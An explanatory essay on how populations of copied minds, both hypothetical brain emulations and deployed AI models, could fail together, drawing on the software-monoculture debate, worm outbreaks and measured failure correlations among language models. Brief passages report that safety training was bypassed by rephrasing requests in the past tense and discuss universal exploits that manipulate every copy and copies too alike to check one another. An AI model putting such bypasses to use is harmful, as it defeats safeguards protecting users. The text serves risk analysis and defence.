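# Correlated failure in populations of identical copied minds

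## What copied minds are and why their failures could coincide

A copied mind is a mind that runs as software, so whoever holds its file can start it more than once. This file is called the template, and it might be a scan of a person's brain or a trained AI model. Each mind started from the template is a copy, or instance, and gathers its own experience from then on. A snapshot is a saved state of one mind at one moment. Whoever holds the snapshot can use it to restart the mind after an accident or to make more copies, in which case it becomes a template too.

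Copying a mind copies its weaknesses. If a certain argument, illness or software bug disables one copy, it may well disable others, since they began identical. A population in which most members share one design is called a monoculture. In a monoculture of minds, a single flaw could disable billions of them at about the same time. Failure correlation measures how far one copy's failure predicts another's, from 0 (copies fail independently) to 1 (they always fail together). The population's safety depends largely on this value.

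### Brain emulations and AI models

Much of the theory concerns whole brain emulation, which does not exist yet. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the plan as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that an emulation reproduces the internal causes of a brain's outputs, whereas a simulation only matches the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. If that is right, a faithful emulation would also inherit the original person's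 susceptibilities, including any that never appeared during that person's life.

Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete wiring diagrams exist for adult fruit-fly brains, but that no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who has come round to the idea of brain emulation expects the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades, but not in the next few years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, though its feasibility is still in question. Claims about copied human minds therefore rest on argument, because there is no emulated person to check them against.

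AI models already run as copies. A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and an operator runs the same weights for many users at once. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider where a mind might be located in such a system, if there is one. They distinguish the model itself, the physical instance (a processor running the model at a given time) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). The physical instance is a poor candidate, because data centres in different states may handle successive steps of one conversation, while a single processor serves many conversations in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance or one of two alternatives based on the persona that the model adopts, but they don't choose among the three. Concern about shared flaws doesn't depend on that choice, because a defect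 in the weights affects every conversation however many minds there are.

### Why theorists expect few templates and many copies

Copying a trained mind costs far less than training one. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) explores what this would mean for an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". An employer could train one em and copy it a million times, spreading the cost of training over a million workers. Because employers could have as many copies of the best worker as they wanted, they would have little use for the second best. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one original human a clan, and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If ten billion working ems were divided evenly among 1,000 clans, each clan would have ten million members. An uneven division seems more likely, and it would make the largest clans far larger. Hanson also expects that employers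 will usually copy whole teams together, so the mix of personalities in one office would recur in thousands of others.

Hanson's figure of 1,000 assumes cheap emulations, competitive markets and light regulation. He sets his parameters to either the most likely values or simple ones that make further analysis easier, so the figure is not an ordinary forecast. He allows that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though it would need surveillance that is hard to manage.

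*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how the population could become still more uniform. Human productivity varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so an emulation's owner could save its state at regular intervals and find the moment of peak performance. The owner could then start a copy from that snapshot for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Owners could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. With wages close to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for computers to run on.

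Shulman calls the winners superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A superorganism could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one saved state. It would let each copy work only briefly, then delete it and start another from that state, so that no copy's loyalties had time to drift. In Shulman's example of a nuclear-style exchange, retaliation destroys 90% of a superorganism's members, and the loss is no worse for it than everyday deletion and replacement. That is true only if the surviving tenth is sound. A flaw in the saved state would also be in the survivors and in the archive they rebuilt from.

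In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that a population of short-lived copies of one central em would innovate less, because copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He adds that species and human organisations share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. But he grants that, at some efficient scale of training, all the workers on a given range of tasks will be copies of the same intensely trained em. Both sides therefore accept that copies of one em could fill a whole line of work, which is enough to make correlated failure a concern, even though they disagree about whether one lineage would run a civilisation.

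The cost of developing AI also limits how many different models exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developing a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that there are few such models because only well-funded developers can afford to build them, and that on current trends many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) will run on a small number of similar models.

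### What spare copies can and cannot absorb

There is a serious argument that a population of copies is nearly indestructible because it has so many spares. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether an institution staffed by AI systems could keep its goals for millions of years, starting with small hardware errors. If a system stores the same data several times, the probability that random local damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. For example, if each copy is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³, or about 0.0003, and a majority of five with probability about 0.00001.

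The same method works for computation. The operator breaks a long calculation into parts, runs each part several times on different hardware, and passes on the most common answer. Keeping the error rate constant over *w* operations requires the hardware to grow only in proportion to log *w*. The total work is therefore proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even for enormous calculations. To survive larger accidents, the institution keeps its data centres far apart, so that if an earthquake destroys one, the institution can rebuild it from the others. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the remaining threats are "global catastrophes or intelligent action".

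The same text also explains the limit of this argument. Error-correcting methods assume that errors are somewhat independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but false for larger interference. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, and no arrangement of data inside the computer helps. A flaw in the template is similar because it affects every copy. If the flaw makes all the copies err together on one occasion in a hundred, their vote will be unanimously wrong with probability 0.01, whether there are three copies or five billion.

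A second gap in error correction is that it "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". If a copy is persuaded by a clever argument to commit sabotage, its hardware is still computing perfectly. Better error correction more exactly preserves whatever in the template made the argument persuasive.

*AGI and Lock-in* addresses this problem. To guard against effectively random changes in the AI systems' values, it proposes frequent resets to a tested state and majority votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds. For inputs that make the systems go wrong systematically, it suggests that the institution modify the design or keep its systems away from such inputs. Either remedy works only if someone finds the dangerous input before it has reached every system. The argument also assumes that the institution has uncontested military and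 economic dominance and can watch and restrain its rivals. A population that lives among enemies and criminals lacks this protection. A universal exploit (an input or attack that works on every copy of a template, or nearly every one) would make "intelligent action" against such a population easy, because the attacker would no longer have to destroy data centres on every continent.

### How many copies come to fail together

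In a common-cause failure, several units fail because of one shared flaw or event, without affecting one another. An example is a date bug that halts every copy at midnight. Contagion is failure that passes from one copy to another through contact or messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple case in which one AI agent passes on a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid. It also reports a study by Barrak of a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

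Cutting the links between copies stops contagion but not common-cause failure, so it can help tell the two apart. A defender who relies on isolation alone is therefore protected only against contagion. In a monoculture, the two also reinforce each other. Agents built on the same model have the same blind spots, so the receiver is less likely to notice the sender's mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly lists poor mutual oversight among the dangers of homogeneous agents, because a copy is a weak check on another copy's work.

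Copies may also act the same way when none of them has malfunctioned, because they reason alike. Hanson describes a use for this, in which two ems each put a short-lived copy into a sealed "safe" that lets out a single bit of information. One copy explains a secret to the other, which reports only whether it agrees. The em that receives this verdict can trust it because its own copy made the judgment.

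The same likeness is a hazard in a market. If every copy sees the same news and decides to sell, the price can collapse even though each copy reasoned soundly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports synchronised errors among language-model traders in simulated markets and traces them to unstated assumptions that the models share. Two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weaker models from the same company. These results suggest that models need not be literal copies to act in unison, though real markets contain other forces that might weaken or strengthen the effect.

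As for the shared weakness itself, it can take at least these forms:

- An exploitable bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tended to err on the same forecasting questions and in the same direction, though different firms had built them.
- A manipulation that works. Researchers have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, as Bengio and colleagues report.
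- A psychological breakdown. Shulman imagines alterations that make emulations more productive and also likelier to go insane, which competition then forces on everyone.
- A software fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers a flaw that one large AI provider introduces by accident and that quickly reaches every application built on its models.

### What copies do not share

In Hanson's account, a new em starts with exactly the memories and mental habits of the mind it was copied from, and their experiences then diverge. A copy that has spent ten years in a hospital might well respond differently to a swindler than one that has spent ten years in a bank. Nobody has run the experiment, so we don't know how much their responses would differ.

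The only part of an AI instance that is private to it is its context, which consists of the text of its conversation and the internal state the model builds from that text. Beckmann and Butlin stress how rich this state is. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction after 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) draws on 64,000 separate streams of information from those earlier positions. Some prompts change a model's behaviour radically, so two instances of the same weights can be in very different states when a problem occurs.

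Identical copies can also answer the same question differently by chance, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token and the program then draws one at random. This protects some copies only temporarily. If a manipulation succeeds on 30% of attempts, 70% of copies will resist the first attempt, but after ten independent attempts about 97% will have been manipulated at least once.

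Efficient management reduces these differences. Hanson expects short-lived copies, which end within a working day, to do most of the work, and Shulman describes a superorganism that resets its members to keep them loyal. Either practice keeps copies close to their template by preventing them from accumulating the experience that might have made them differ.

Present-day instances often share more than weights. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists prompt templates, tool definitions and the collections of text that agents consult among the shared dependencies through which one change can affect a whole fleet. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system whose 21 agents build portfolios by different methods. If all of them run on one base model, correlated errors could turn the apparent variety into "a single hidden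 bet". The methods are fixed algorithms that do not depend on the language model, so the risk lies mainly in the step where agents judge one another's work.

### Present reliance on a few AI models

Bengio and colleagues describe dependence on a few models as a source of "single points of failure". These models, mostly developed in the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of users. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, harming several sectors at once. Changing supplier may not remove the danger, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. Models are hard to repair after release because repairs disrupt the services that run on them.

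The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred to many millions of users and raised a further problem with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If a fault turns up later, the developer has no practical way to withdraw copies already in circulation. However, open release also lets many more people search for faults.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It also notes that each provider maintains several families of models with different failure modes, so a provider's whole business need not fail at once. Market share measures exposure to a shared flaw, but estimating how often such a flaw would bring services down together requires measurements of failure correlation. Computer-security specialists had already raised the concern about market concentration in a 2003 report on Microsoft,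 whose software then ran on most of the world's personal computers.

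## The software monoculture argument and how far it applies to minds

Seven computer-security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers vulnerable to the same attacks at the same time. People who worry about uniform AI models still cite them. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, warns of a "vulnerability monoculture" in which models trained to imitate a larger model inherit its exploitable defects. The 2003 argument was about ordinary computers, so each of its premises needs checking before anyone applies it to copied minds.

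### The argument and its remedies

The software monoculture argument begins with how many computers ran the same software. According to the market-research firm IDC, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Users could not easily switch because everyone they exchanged documents with used Microsoft Office, which was closely tied to Windows.

The shared software also has flaws, and many of them remain unpatched. Geer and colleagues use a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones, so the rule implies 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This figure is inferred from code size, not from a count of flaws. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days. Ordinary users did not keep up because they did not understand the patches,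 and operators of critical systems did not keep up because they could not risk installing them casually. Above a certain level of complexity, a repair is also likely to introduce a new flaw.

When nearly all computers share a vulnerability, attackers can automate their work with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. The worm's author hardly needs to allow for differences between targets. Each captured computer starts attacking others, so the failure cascades. Spare computers do not help if the attack can reach them too. Geer and colleagues therefore distinguish redundancy, which protects against random faults, from diversification, which limits how far an attack can spread.

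"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" recommended that governments prevent any operating system from running on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also called for Microsoft to publish the specifications other firms needed to build compatible replacements, and to offer Office on competing systems such as Linux. It argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would have little value because it would create two monopolies.

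The publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about Microsoft during the 1990s antitrust proceedings. It said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reports that Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake, which did business with Microsoft, the day after publication. Both companies denied that Microsoft was involved, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

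### The worm outbreaks

Geer and colleagues pointed to several recent outbreaks, including Nimda and Slammer. They did not name Code Red, which came shortly before Nimda, and Witty followed six months after their report. Researchers measured these worms mainly by recording the attacks that reached particular parts of the Internet. CAIDA (2001), a research group in San Diego, measured Code Red. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports observations of Nimda from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) and *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) report measurements of those two worms.

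| Worm | Outbreak | Computers infected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | More than 359,000 | Under 14 hours, with over 2,000 a minute at the peak |
| Nimda | 18 September 2001 | 63,000 seen attacking one laboratory over several months | From almost no attacks there to nearly 100 a second in half an hour |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 | Over 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes |
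| Witty | 19 March 2004 | At most 12,000 | Most vulnerable computers within 45 minutes |

Geer and colleagues write that Nimda and Slammer attacked "millions" of Windows computers. If they meant infections, the figure looks too high for Slammer, although Moore and colleagues say the true total may be considerably above 75,000. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, also stopped working. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Many sites began filtering out the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every computer it could.

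Staniford and colleagues model Code Red with the standard equation for an epidemic in a closed population:

d*a*/d*t* = *Ka*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the fraction of vulnerable computers already infected, *t* is the time in hours, and *K* is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected computer finds per hour at the start. The infection grows exponentially at first, then slows as uninfected targets run out. In July, *K* was about 1.8. The worm shut down at midnight and restarted on 1 August, when *K* was only about 0.7 because owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers. A worm that tries addresses at random finds vulnerable computers in proportion to how common they are, so halving a design's share halves both the worm's initial speed and the number of possible victims.

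A well-prepared attacker can avoid most of that delay by collecting a list of vulnerable addresses beforehand. The Witty worm infected 110 computers in its first ten seconds, and Shannon and Moore conclude that its author either had such a list or already controlled a set of computers. Diversity limits the damage from this kind of attack but does little to slow it.

Sameness can also hurt the attacker. In the first version of Code Red, every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order and infected few computers. Six days later somebody released a corrected version. Moore, Shannon and claffy estimate in *Code-Red* that the worm and its successors caused more than $2.6 billion in damage.

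### Objections and replies

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, argued that attackers go after whatever is popular, whatever its design. InternetNews reports his example of Macintosh users, who regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. On this view, replacing Windows would only move the attacks elsewhere. Geer himself said that an all-Linux world "would be just as bad", so the two men disagreed less than it seems. Popularity is one way a monoculture does harm. Staniford and colleagues expect worm authors to study uniform, widely used services most closely, because a flaw there yields more victims and faster spread. Rarity does not guarantee safety, since the Witty worm attacked firewall products from a much smaller company than Microsoft, but it did keep the number of victims to 12,000.

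Others denied that there was a monoculture. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, pointed out that Windows computers differed in their settings, patches, firewalls and antivirus programs. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, largely accepted this point. He credits such differences, together with the rapid release of patches, for the Storm worm reaching only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, had already answered Ranum that a monoculture requires only that common vulnerability exceed a critical threshold, not that machines be identical. He adds that people may recognise this threshold only after they have crossed it. This is a better definition, but a defender cannot apply it without estimating the threshold in advance. Geer also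 argues that attackers make their victims more alike, since a worm may enter different computers through ten different flaws and leave the same back door in all of them.

*Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents opposing views, mainly on the cost of diversity. Dave Aucsmith argued that standardising saves money on purchasing, operation and maintenance, and that a firm with several operating systems would have to develop its own applications for each. He wrote that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. He also noted that organisms vary in their defences but share basic chemistry such as the Krebs cycle, by which cells obtain energy. In his view, computers were similar, with varied defences and standard interfaces. Geer focused on the costs of uniformity. Farmers who grow a single crop need ever more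 fertiliser, pesticide and surveillance, and he thought system administrators' labour played the same part in computing.

Aucsmith's comparison is persuasive for a single airline. If a defect grounds its fleet, the airline loses money, but its passengers can fly with competitors. The comparison would be much less persuasive if every airline flew the same aircraft, which is closer to the situation that worried Geer.

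A related objection is that one well-guarded system may be safer than several poorly guarded ones. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asks whether a firm's staff could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each. Schneier agrees that a single operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. The objection is good where attackers rely on known flaws, as Slammer's author did, but weaker where they use flaws the defenders have not found, because even the best-maintained computers have those. Witty's victims were careful people who had installed firewalls. The worm appeared the day after the flaw was announced and got in through the firewall itself.

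Schneier also doubts that a few alternatives would add much diversity. He points out that South American farmers have hundreds of varieties of potato, and that by comparison "two is little better than one". In a 2004 debate with Geer, reported by eWeek, Microsoft's chief security strategist Scott Charney argued that operating systems would need to diversify "into millions", because Slammer had affected the whole Internet by infecting a tiny fraction of 1% of its machines. In Charney's example, traffic from infected computers slows healthy ones. Diversity does little to prevent that, but it leaves more healthy computers that can keep working afterwards.

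Geer's *The Evolution of Security*, in ACM Queue, gives some evidence that limited diversity helps. In simulations at George Mason University, the risk of general collapse jumped when about 40% of computers were alike. If that is right, the 50% cap proposed in 2003 was too high, though the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold for minds. Geer's other example is the honeybee. A queen mates with an average of about 12 males, at the risk of dying on the flight and leaving her colony without a queen. In an experiment, colonies with many fathers caught infections as often as colonies with one, but a larger share of their workers survived, and the outcome varied less. A dozen fathers is far fewer than the millions of variants that Charney thought necessary.

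Schneier's strongest point is that attackers often need only one way in. A network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so mixing designs gives an intruder more weaknesses to choose from. This helps a spy who wants a password stored on every computer, because breaking into any one of them is enough. An attacker who wants to stop every computer, however, has to defeat every design. Copied minds are exposed to both kinds of attack, since every copy knows whatever the original knew when the template was made. Diversifying them would make it harder to disable them all but might make it easier to steal a secret they share.

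In ACM Queue, Geer restates the question as a choice between computers that are all alike and computers that are all different. An owner can manage identical computers with large-scale automation, but "their protective coating has to be flawless or they all die together". Different computers are harder to manage, but no single attack gets them all. Geer seeks to minimise the combined cost of protection and failures, and concludes that the best number of failures is greater than zero. This reasoning suits losses from which a population can recover. It is less helpful for a failure that leaves no survivors, because there is no later period in which the savings could offset the loss.

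Birman and Schneider, in *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, report on a workshop that tried to settle the monoculture question by type of attack. A monoculture defends well against configuration attacks, which exploit badly chosen settings, because experts can choose the settings once for everybody. It amplifies technology attacks, which exploit errors in the software, though artificial diversity can stop some of them. Trust attacks, which abuse misplaced trust, need a different defence. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) later recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which a program varies the details of each installation.

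### Applying the premises to minds

Copied minds could be more alike than Windows computers were. Many Windows owners chose their own settings and protection, and the resulting differences helped to contain Storm. A workforce restarted every morning from one snapshot has no such variety. Long-lived copies would vary more, but a firewall is designed to block attacks, whereas a copy's years of work would protect it from a particular manipulation only if some of that experience happened to be relevant.

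Varied users also gave Windows computers some protection. The ILOVEYOU virus, another of the report's examples, arrived as an email attachment that recipients had to open, and many did not. Copies of one person would tend to make the same choice. The premise of sameness is therefore stronger for copied minds than for Windows computers, especially for short-lived copies.

The monoculture argument also assumes that flaws stay open. In 2003, software flaws usually stayed open because people had not installed an existing patch. For a mind, there may be no patch. Suppose an emulated man will believe almost anything from someone who sounds like his dead father. Removing this weakness might mean weakening his attachment to his father. He could reasonably refuse, and if someone made the change anyway, it's debatable whether the result would still be him. Nobody knows how to make such an edit. The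 warning that repairs can introduce new flaws probably applies to a brain at least as much as to Windows. Restoring the man from a snapshot would undo the harm, but it would also erase what he had learned from the experience, leaving him as gullible as before.

Two things, however, could make copied minds easier to protect. A mind can learn from a warning, which is a kind of repair that doesn't change its character. Warnings would help against confidence tricks, though presumably not against an image that triggers a seizure. And if a single operator runs all the copies, it can update them together, so none has to be left unpatched like the machines Slammer infected. But a faulty update would reach every copy just as quickly, as happened to Windows computers in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

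The premise that attacks are fast and automated loses the most force when the argument is applied to minds. The whole Slammer worm fitted in a single 404-byte packet, and receiving it was enough to infect a vulnerable server. Persuading a mind usually takes longer, and the mind may notice the attempt, refuse and warn the others. The premise holds up better for today's AI models, since a single message can be enough to get round their safety training.

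A mind's vigilance is least useful against the attacks that would do the most damage, which are those that work on every copy. If a manipulation fools only half the copies, the other half can notice it and raise the alarm. If it seems like a good argument to one copy and therefore to all of them, no copy is left to do so. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes this problem for AI agents built on one base model. A single input can make all of them fail together, and their agreement then looks like evidence that they are right.

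Cascading failure also applies to copied minds, since a copy that has been persuaded can try to persuade others. It knows which argument worked on itself, and the others may trust it more than they would a stranger. But an attacker might not need a cascade. Unlike a worm, which had to reach its victims one by one, somebody who can alter a document that every copy reads can present the same argument to all of them at once.

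Extra copies of a mind, like extra copies of a program, cannot protect against a flaw they all share, and the case for diversification applies to minds too. Different templates can be combined within each job as well as assigned to separate jobs. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers what happens when a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type. Several different algorithms can do better than a single algorithm that is only as good as each of them, but combining them into one "ensemble" can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better. The equivalent for minds would be the same panel of different templates in every office. However, the finding concerns the quality of decisions, and a flaw in the software that combined the panel's votes would affect every office.

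Unlike ordinary software, an emulated mind can be attacked through its psychology as well as through the emulator, the program that runs it. The 2003 argument applies fully to the emulator. An attacker who controlled it could stop, copy or alter the minds without persuading any of them. The minds might not notice, because the attacker could also alter the processes they would use to notice.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the safety of emulation depends partly on the security of the computers that run it. Developing the technology openly appears to make it safer if those computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open development.

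Diversity in one layer does not protect the other. A thousand clans running on one emulator would share all its flaws, and one template would have the same psychological weaknesses on ten different emulators. Some common machinery is unavoidable, as Aucsmith said of the Krebs cycle. Geer, discussing the same cycle, notes that working infrastructure tends to contain only what is essential and that organisms protect the genes for it more than any others. On that model, the shared software beneath a population of minds should be as small as possible and very heavily guarded. The Witty worm is a warning against adding a protective program to every machine without asking what flaws the program brings.

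Birman and Schneider's combination of uniform software and automated diversity could suit the emulator. It would do little against manipulation, which most resembles a trust attack, so the defender would have to rely largely on the copies' own judgement. Copied minds are safer than Windows computers mainly because they have this judgement, but less safe because they are more alike and harder to repair. Since the copies also share their judgement, its value as a defence depends on how often some of them resist an attack that fools the others.

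## Estimating how strongly copies fail together

An operator can measure how often some copies succeed where others fail by giving many copies the same tasks and recording which copies fail each task. The operator can then calculate the failure correlation, ρ, from these results. The chance that every copy fails at once is harder to estimate, because it can differ enormously between two populations with the same ρ.

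### The measurement

The procedure has five steps:

1. Define failure so precisely that two people scoring the same record would agree. A bank might count every approval of a fraudulent payment.
2. Choose tasks that vary in kind and difficulty and resemble what the copies will meet at work.
3. Give every task to every copy separately. If the copies can talk to one another, contagion will look like common-cause failure.
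4. Write 1 for each failure and 0 for each success, calculate the correlation between each pair of copies, and average the results.
5. Study the tail, meaning the tasks on which all or nearly all the copies failed.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the second step with five fraud-detection agents that receive the same transactions, some legitimate and some following fraud patterns the agents have never seen. If all five confidently approve the same new fraud, they share a blind spot. Comparing the wording of their answers would be less informative, because agents can express the same idea in different words or reach similar sentences by different reasoning.

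The fourth step uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, known as the phi coefficient when the data are ones and zeros. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to nine AI models that each classified the same 1,000 items, which gives 36 pairs to average. If each copy fails with probability *p*, and two copies both fail with probability *q*, then

ρ = (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If each copy fails on 10% of tasks, two copies that fail independently both fail on 1% of them. If the correlation between their failures, ρ, is 0.5, they both fail on 5.5%, so when one copy fails, the other also fails 55% of the time.

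A sample of a few dozen copies is enough to estimate ρ, the correlation between two copies' failures, even in a population of a billion copies with about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. The estimate can also be made from just the number of failures on each task. If the variance of that number is *D* times what it would be for *n* independent copies, then ρ is (*D* − 1)/(*n* − 1). *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses this method on the votes of five models. The variance of the vote count was about three times what it would be for independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.52.

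The estimate of ρ depends on the choice of tasks. Copies restarted from one snapshot all have the same chance of failing on a given task, and ρ is then the variance of that chance across tasks, divided by *p*(1 − *p*). A test made up of very easy and very hard questions will therefore produce a high ρ, even for unrelated minds. The operator can find out how much the shared template contributes by giving the same tasks to minds from other templates and comparing the results.

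Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) made such a comparison in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred which of two conventions each player was using for hints. Three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were all wrong about a player 1.66 times as often as the player's difficulty and the model's accuracy would predict. The two least accurate models showed no such excess. When every copy fails, the result is equally bad whether the cause is a hard task or a peculiarity of the template, but changing templates can remove only the second cause.

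### How many independent minds the copies are worth

People often use several minds in order to average out their errors. Let each of *n* copies make an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

The average of *m* independent minds would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

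*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| ρ | Ten copies | Forty copies | A billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.679 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one family than from interviewing ten strangers. It assumes that every error has the same variance. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that when the variances differ, the effective number is not an exact ratio of variances. This matters little for copies of one template but more for a mixture of strong and weak minds.

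In *RoPoLL* (2026), a pool of 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets, which caps the pool at the equivalent of about two independent judges. In practice, the benefit of adding judges began to fade at about three.

### The prediction-market study

The last two rows of the table use correlations measured by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, which tested whether a market of AI traders would pool information as a market of people is supposed to. Ten agents, all running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each began with $100 and traded on 50 questions over three rounds. Each question offered one true and one false answer from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On its turn, each agent saw the current price and bought shares in an answer if its confidence in that answer exceeded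 the price.

The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for an agent working alone. The margin of error was about five percentage points, so the market may not have been worse, but there is no sign that it was better. Markets of five, 20 and 40 agents did about equally well, and the measured effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 in all of them.

Agents that see one another's prices might fail together through contagion, so Begin and colleagues also ran agents singly, using four small models from different developers. Two runs of the same model had an average ρ of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. At the average ρ, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a billion would be equivalent to about 1.5. Runs of different models had an average ρ of 0.396, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Using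 different models therefore helped, but much less than it would have if the models failed independently.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 71% to 62%. The operator can therefore partly control how correlated AI copies are.

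Training also affects how strongly copies fail together. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers preferred in a set of judgements. This training raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Developers use such training to make models more helpful and better behaved, and here it also made their mistakes more uniform.

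The figure of 0.679 has several weaknesses as an estimate for other populations. The questions had only two possible answers. They were also about popular misconceptions, so models trained on similar text may share more errors on them than on ordinary work. The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated, and it describes an average of errors, whereas a market gives more weight to richer traders. The models in the four-developer comparison had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

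Measurements on other tasks vary widely, so a value of ρ from one kind of work should not be applied to another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges had an average ρ of 0.206, so even when all ten agreed, they provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, with a ρ of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Even programs written by different AI coding agents failed together 429 times in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

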